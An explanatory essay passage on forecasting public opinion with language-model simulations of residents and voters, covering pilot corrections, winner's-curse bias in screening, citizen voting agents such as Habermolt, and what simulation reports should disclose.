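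Gilbert and colleagues, quoted in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Bownds, 2009), say that another person's report is a better guide than imagination when people react similarly and imagine poorly, but a worse one when their reactions differ a lot and they imagine well. The researchers couldn't say which situation is more common in everyday life.

A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose different people's reactions to the same event have a standard deviation of σ. If one person's reaction is used to predict another's, the typical error is √2 × σ. With the average of m people's reactions, it is

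σ × √(1 + 1/m)

On a 100-point scale with σ = 10, one stranger's report is typically off by 14 points and the average of 20 reports by 10. Both are more accurate than the forecasts of a person who is typically off by 20 points about their own outcomes. If σ is 25, the errors rise to 35 and 26 points, and the person's own forecast is more accurate.

A council that only wants the average verdict has an easier task, because individual differences mostly cancel out. Even with σ = 25, the average of 400 randomly chosen residents of a car-free city is typically within about 1.3 points of that city's true average. It matters more whether the two cities are alike. If the car-free city has better trams, its residents may be happier with the change for that reason. Some of the people who hated the change may have moved away, and cities where most residents hated it may have reopened their streets to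 cars.

The people who give the reports don't always need to be close matches. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that a stranger's reaction was sometimes as useful as a friend's. The timing of the report matters more. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) advises someone considering a cruise to ask a passenger who has just got off the ship. Someone who took the cruise years ago would have to rely on memory.

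An analyst can also give a language model recent reports from a car-free city and ask it to predict how residents elsewhere would feel. This is similar to anchoring a simulation on real survey answers, except that the answers come from people who have lived with the policy. The model then has to estimate only how the verdict would differ in the second city, which should be easier than predicting the whole verdict from a description.

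### Correcting the forecast with a pilot

A pilot gives the council lived verdicts on its own plan. Suppose it closes the streets of one district to cars for six months and surveys the same 400 residents before and after. Questioning the same people shows who changed their mind, which the Stockholm surveys could not, and the council doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory of what they used to think. In this invented example, half of the residents approve beforehand:

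| View before the pilot | Residents | Approve after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 200 | 176 (88%) |
| Opposed | 200 | 96 (48%) |
| All | 400 | 272 (68%) |

The council can use these figures to turn described verdicts into predicted lived ones. If D is the share of people elsewhere in the city who approve of the description, and they change their minds at the same rates, the predicted share after living with the change is

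L̂ = 0.88 × D + 0.48 × (1 − D) = 0.48 + 0.40 × D

For D = 0.55, from the earlier example, the formula gives 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, or 70%. With 400 people in the pilot and a survey of similar size elsewhere, chance adds a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

The council should use a D that it has already corrected with real answers. If it has only the raw simulation, which put approval at 62%, the formula gives about 73%. Multiplying D by 0.40 reduces the simulation's 7-point error to about 3 points. The error shrinks only because people's earlier answers were a weak guide to their later ones, and it would have remained in full if nobody had changed their mind.

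Missing responses can distort the result. If 40 of the 128 residents who still oppose the closure don't answer the second survey, approval will appear to be 272 out of 360, or 76%, instead of 68%. The council should therefore work hard to reach people who have dropped out, including those who have moved away.

Opinion may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the pilot. To check, the council can survey a similar district where the streets stay open. If approval there rises by 5 points over the same six months, perhaps because petrol has become more expensive, the council can credit only 13 of the pilot district's 18 points to living with the closure. If the council surveys the rest of the city after the pilot, the results will already include the 5-point rise, so applying the full 18-point correction would count it twice.

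A temporary closure of one district also differs from a permanent closure of the whole centre. Drivers can avoid one district by taking the next road, and a shopkeeper may put up with bad trade for six months but not for six years. Rents might rise only after the change becomes permanent. A longer pilot can reveal more of these effects, but residents who know it will end may still judge it more kindly than a permanent closure, or refuse to change their habits for it.

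### When the new outcome is unlike the old ones

The correction uses only the share of people who approve beforehand, so it gives the same forecast for any policy with the same initial support. Suppose the council proposes to collect rubbish every two weeks instead of every week, and 55% approve of the description. The formula again predicts 70%. If smelly bins in summer reduce approval to 35%, the corrected forecast is 35 points too high, while the uncorrected one is only 20 points too high. The formula would have failed in the same way for year-round summer time in the United States, where support fell sharply.

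Data on several policies would help, but the council would need many of them. Suppose it has before-and-after surveys for five traffic schemes, in which support changed by +19, +17, +15, +8 and −4 points. The average is +11 and the standard deviation is about 9.4. If such changes follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next scheme is

11 ± 2.78 × 9.4 × √(1 + 1/5)

or roughly −17 to +39 points. The 2.78 is large because five results give only a rough idea of how much such schemes vary. Surveying ten times as many residents about each one would barely narrow the range, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the schemes. Even this range applies only if the next scheme is the same kind of policy as the first five. It would be of no use for the rubbish collection.

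With more cases, an analyst could include features of each policy in the correction, such as whether its drawbacks are easier to notice than its benefits. The analyst should test such a correction by leaving out one policy at a time, fitting the correction to the rest and predicting the missing one. Leaving out random residents instead would be too easy a test, because the correction would already have been fitted to other residents' verdicts on the same policy.

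A distant future may have no similar case, but an analyst can still look for people who have lived with parts of it. If machines did most paid work, for example, most people might live without a job, and retired and unemployed people could describe what that is like. But unemployed people today live among people who work, usually have less money than their neighbours and may feel ashamed. Someone without a job in a society where hardly anyone has one might feel very different, and no survey taken today can measure that difference.

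## Deciding what a simulated verdict may be used for

A council could use the same simulated residents to find a confusing word in a questionnaire or to replace a referendum on the car-free centre. A mistake about the questionnaire wastes an hour, but a wrong referendum result could impose a policy that most residents would have voted down. The council should therefore demand more evidence before relying on the simulation for decisions where an error would do more harm.

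| Use | What an error costs | Evidence to demand first | Whom to ask in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretesting questions | A badly worded question slips through | The model gives usable, stable replies | A few residents of different ages and backgrounds |
| Screening many options | A good option gets dropped | The model ranked earlier options correctly, including some newer than its training data | A random sample, about the finalists |
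| Informing a decision | The council chooses a policy that residents dislike | The model beats simple baselines, and real answers to this very question confirm the result | A random sample, extra people from the groups with most to lose, and people who have lived with a similar policy |
| Replacing a vote or consultation | Residents also lose their say | No accuracy test is enough by itself | Everyone entitled to take part |

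Pretesting a questionnaire on simulated people is the safest use because real people answer it afterwards. Even so, finding a problem is more informative than finding none, because simulated respondents tend to be too well informed. They may understand a question about "access exemptions" that half the city would misread.

Screening has the most encouraging evidence, mainly from the study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments. That study has now appeared in Nature, but QUT, an Australian university, warns that simulated respondents are no direct substitute for people. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* shows why the size of a predicted effect needs checking. After Ipsos' AI personas read statements from local candidates in the 2024 British election, four out of five preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, whereas real voters seldom switch that easily. Ipsos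 expected personas to be most useful in early creative work.

When a simulation informs a decision, it helps to separate the goal from the means. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes simulations that researchers built with emergency planners, hoping to inform policy directly. The planners explained that their policy of protecting life and property would not change, but the simulations helped them improve the procedures for carrying it out. A council that has decided to close the centre could likewise simulate where to put loading bays. It can check the bay locations by watching the vans, but whether to close the centre depends on what residents want.

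Some groups need a bigger role than answering a survey. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that the people a simulation represents should help choose its scenarios and the outcomes it measures, not only comment on the results. Disabled residents might point out, for example, that the council measured journey times but not whether they could still reach a doctor. For marginalised groups, Luo and colleagues also want developers to check the model against what members of those groups report, because official records may reflect past discrimination. If developers can't make that check, the council should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently.

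### When a party may simulate a focus group

In a focus group, typically six to ten people discuss a topic while a researcher observes. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate one. Under these rules, a party should first ask what the simulated group is for.

Even when the stakes are low, Novelli and colleagues accept only real participants for studying how people form and justify their views in conversation. Language models tend to agree too readily, drift out of their roles and leave out unusual opinions. In political debates simulated by Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, agents assigned to opposing camps still reverted towards the model's usual social norms.

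If the party only wants to compare messages or test how they stand up to attack, a simulation can help, and the requirements depend on the stakes:

| Stakes | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Invented personas, or personas based on data about real people |
| Real choices that are limited and fairly easy to reverse | Personas based on real data, with a round of questions to real people to correct them |
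| Errors that spread widely, as in paid advertising | Correction with real people, and a test on real people before the party uses the message |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters prefer message A and show little interest in C. In three live groups, A does well but raises different doubts than it did in the simulation, and B moves people most, so the party chooses B. It then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, finds a weakness about cost, rewrites the message and tests it on another live group before buying advertisements.

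These rules are sensible, but they only specify kinds of data and don't require any level of accuracy. A party could base its personas on real data, ask a few voters to correct them and still have a simulation that predicts worse than a lookup table. A simulation therefore has to pass the accuracy tests as well.

Novelli and colleagues also worry about the effect on the party itself. Under deadline pressure, staff will choose the method that takes hours over the one that takes weeks. After several campaigns, they may no longer be able to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and they can't relearn that skill in the middle of a crisis.

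A more accurate simulation is also more useful to people with bad intentions. Luo and colleagues point out that a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help improve immigrants' access to housing or help a government plan deportations. Novelli and colleagues would forbid three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, finding messages that keep certain groups from voting, and perfecting disinformation.

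### Why the winning option looks better than it is

Screening has a statistical problem even when the simulation is right on average. Suppose a council scores twenty policies that residents would all like equally, and each simulated score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest score is the one with the luckiest error. On average, the largest of twenty draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87, so the winner appears to beat the average by

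5 × 1.87 = 9.3 points

although it is no better than the rest. The illusion grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | Apparent lead of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |

In practice some policies really are better. If true approval also varies between policies with a standard deviation of σ_T, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ_E, the expected real lead is

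real lead = apparent lead × σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

If true approval and the simulation's error each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 7.1. The best-scoring of twenty policies then appears to beat the average by 13.2 points but really beats it by 6.6. The council has still found a better policy than it would have by picking at random. But if average approval is 50%, it will expect 63% and get about 57%.

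Only errors that differ between the options affect how the options compare. If the errors in the estimates for the twenty equally good policies have a correlation of 0.8, the false lead shrinks from 9.3 points to 9.3 × √(1 − 0.8), or 4.2. Adding simulated respondents would not shrink it further.

### Optimising against a simulated judge

The problem gets worse when the council changes the options in response to the scores. Suppose a program rewrites the car-free plan a thousand times and keeps every change that raises simulated approval. It tries far more versions than anyone would list, and it moves steadily towards whatever the model overrates. Improving the tram service costs money and has limits, but calling the plan "community-led" is free. Once the program has made the easy real improvements, more and more of the rise in simulated approval will come from the model's mistakes.

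A simulated verdict can depend heavily on which model acts as judge. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of writing a joint statement for a group of people. Two language models read each person's profile and opinion and judged which of two statements represented that person better. Against the same ordinary statement, a deliberately specific one won 26% of the clear verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini and 87% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. A program optimising for these verdicts would have favoured specific statements with Claude as the judge and avoided them with GPT. The comparison does not show which statements the people themselves would have preferred.

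A second model can expose some of these errors, but the two models will share many others. It is better to ask real people about the finalists, using people whose answers were not used to tune the simulation or in the search. If the council asks 400 residents about each of five finalists, chance will affect their answers too, but it will be unrelated to why the model scored a policy highly, so each result will be right on average.

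Picking the finalist with the highest new score brings back a smaller version of the problem. With 400 people, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so if all five finalists were equally good, the winner's score would be too high by an average of 2.9 points (2.5 × 1.16). A council that needs an accurate figure for the winner should survey another fresh sample about that policy alone. The first survey should also include a few randomly chosen policies that the simulation rejected, because if they score as well as the finalists, the simulation has not helped the council choose.

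Selection can also widen the experience gap, which these surveys do not address. A search for the policy that people like best on paper favours policies that sound better than they are to live with. The council therefore has more reason to run a pilot after a long search than after comparing two plans.

People can produce the same illusion by hand. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction in a party commissions simulations until one supports its position. If the errors of five simulations are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the most favourable result will be 5.8 points too high on average. A faction can get different results by changing the model or the prompt. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that accuracy varied a lot between models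 and that results were very sensitive to prompt wording. The most elaborate simulation is not necessarily the most trustworthy, since Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that giving a model more information could make it less accurate.

The council can guard against this by committing to a model and prompt before it sees any results and by publishing every run. Novelli and colleagues also recommend that different people commission and interpret a simulation, and that outsiders audit high-stakes simulations. Luo and colleagues say that whoever orders a simulation should not control its validation.

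### Agents that vote and deliberate for citizens

In all these cases, someone other than the public decides to simulate it. Supporters of augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, want citizens to have their own software agents. Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, and few people agree with a whole bundle. An agent that modeled a citizen's views could judge each policy separately, which no citizen has time to do.

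*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests the idea with choices that volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers saw random pairs from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers fine-tuned six language models, all now old, on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models were more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. A random sample of the data also matched the preferences of all the participants more closely when a model filled in the missing choices.

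This shows that an agent can learn something about a person beyond their party. But the bundle rule is easy to beat, because it ignores proposals that are popular on both sides. A statistical model of the same choices would have been a harder test.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further and proposes that each citizen's agent should vote on every piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in at any time. Lavi has not tested this and assumes that developers will first solve problems such as bias and made-up facts. Even then, Lavi worries that propaganda could sway millions of agents at once and that hackers could reveal how people vote. The most pressing worry is that politicians would have to give up their own power to set up such a system. Lavi argues that the present system is bad enough to make even a slight chance of success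 worth pursuing.

Low and colleagues' Habermolt is a working platform, though its decisions are not binding. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions without the user, write an opinion, propose a joint statement and rank everyone's proposals. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Users can change anything their agent has written, and the platform then recalculates the result.

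By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The size of the difference is uncertain, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the users who gave one may have had more unusual views. Still, the model seems to have often used its own view where it lacked information about the user, much as models seemed to do when they voted as trustees.

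Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had run on the platform and submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes affects only its future contributions, so the more active an agent has been, the more old mistakes its user has to find.

Such mistakes can change a result even when agents are usually right. Suppose 55% of residents want the car-free centre. If every agent has a 25% chance of voting against its owner's wishes, the plan gets 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5% and still passes. But if the agents are wrong for 30% of supporters and only 10% of opponents, it gets 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 43% and fails, even though the agents are more accurate overall (79% instead of 75%). Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether an agent is fit to vote, because the result depends on which side loses more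 votes to the errors.

### Would a perfectly accurate agent be enough?

Pew Research Center would still object to simulated answers if the technology improved. In the center's *Q&A*, its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately but says a core point of polling is "that we ask real people about their views". Polls let people tell leaders what hardships they face and what they want done. Deane (2026) sets out the resulting rule in *How Pew Research Center is*. Pew's researchers may use AI to sort people's written answers into categories, but they don't use it to create the answers, and they disclose any meaningful use.

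Even if a simulated referendum on the car-free centre matched the real result exactly, residents could object that nobody had asked their permission. Someone who tells an interviewer about their life for a survey hasn't agreed to have a copy of themselves vote on parking. Luo and colleagues call it extractive to use a community's experience in this way without its consent or participation.

Residents would also have no one to hold responsible. They can question a councillor and vote them out. If a simulation goes wrong, the developer can blame the council's instructions, and the council can blame the model. Luo and colleagues add that courts can offer a remedy only if they can trace a decision to an identifiable person or body. They want the official record to name who made each important choice, and affected people to have a formal way to contest it.

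Taking part can also change people. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change minds through argument, and that on Habermolt the agents do most of the arguing. In Stockholm, the referendum may have helped residents accept the congestion charge by giving it democratic backing that a simulated vote with the same result might not have provided.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, raises a further concern in Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. Leaders help shape what the public thinks about. If they learn from AI what people supposedly want and then repeat it in public, real opinion may start to follow the simulated opinion. Later surveys could then make the simulation look more accurate than it was.

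Supporters can reply that existing democracy also falls well short of asking everyone. Public meetings mostly attract people with free evenings, and elected representatives vote on many matters without consulting the public. Low and colleagues hope agents could include people who lack the time or access to take part. The objection about consent is also much weaker when citizens choose and instruct their own agents than when a company builds copies of them.

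That reply justifies letting people use agents, but not counting an agent's vote that its owner has never seen. Habermolt's users could correct their agents and hardly ever did, so a right to intervene is weak evidence of consent. A council could instead have the agent summarise the plan and draft an answer, which would count only if the resident confirmed it. Some residents would confirm without reading, and the council would lose some of the promised scale because others would never reply, but a person would have approved every vote that counted.

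### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a simulated verdict only if they know how researchers produced it. Luo and colleagues want developers to publish a report on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and how people have used it, and to update the report with each new use. Novelli and colleagues say parties should never present simulated findings as public opinion. The word "simulated" should therefore appear in the headline and next to every percentage, because many readers will never reach a note at the end.

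For the car-free centre, the disclosure might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | What adult residents would say in May after reading the attached page. It does not estimate how they will feel after living with the change. |
| Model and date | The exact name and version of the model, its settings, the date its training data ends and the dates of all runs |
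| Persona data | Age, district and household type for 50,000 residents, from the city register, with the legal basis for using them |
| Prompt | The full text, including the description of the plan and the order of the options, and the results from every other version tried |
| Baselines | On ten earlier local questions, the simulation's typical error was 8 points, and that of a statistical model was 7. |
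| Human checks | 54% of 400 randomly chosen residents approved, compared with 62% in the simulation. The corrected estimate is 55%, with a margin of error of 5 points. |
| Lived evidence | None from this city. Surveys from two cities with car-free centres are attached, with the dates and the main differences from this plan. |
| Responsibility | Who paid for the simulation, who ran it, who checked it, and where residents can challenge it |

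If the simulation helped to choose the plan, the report should also state how many options it scored and whether the human checks came before or after the choice. A figure of 62% is more likely to be too high if the plan was chosen as the best of a thousand than if it was the only one the council considered.
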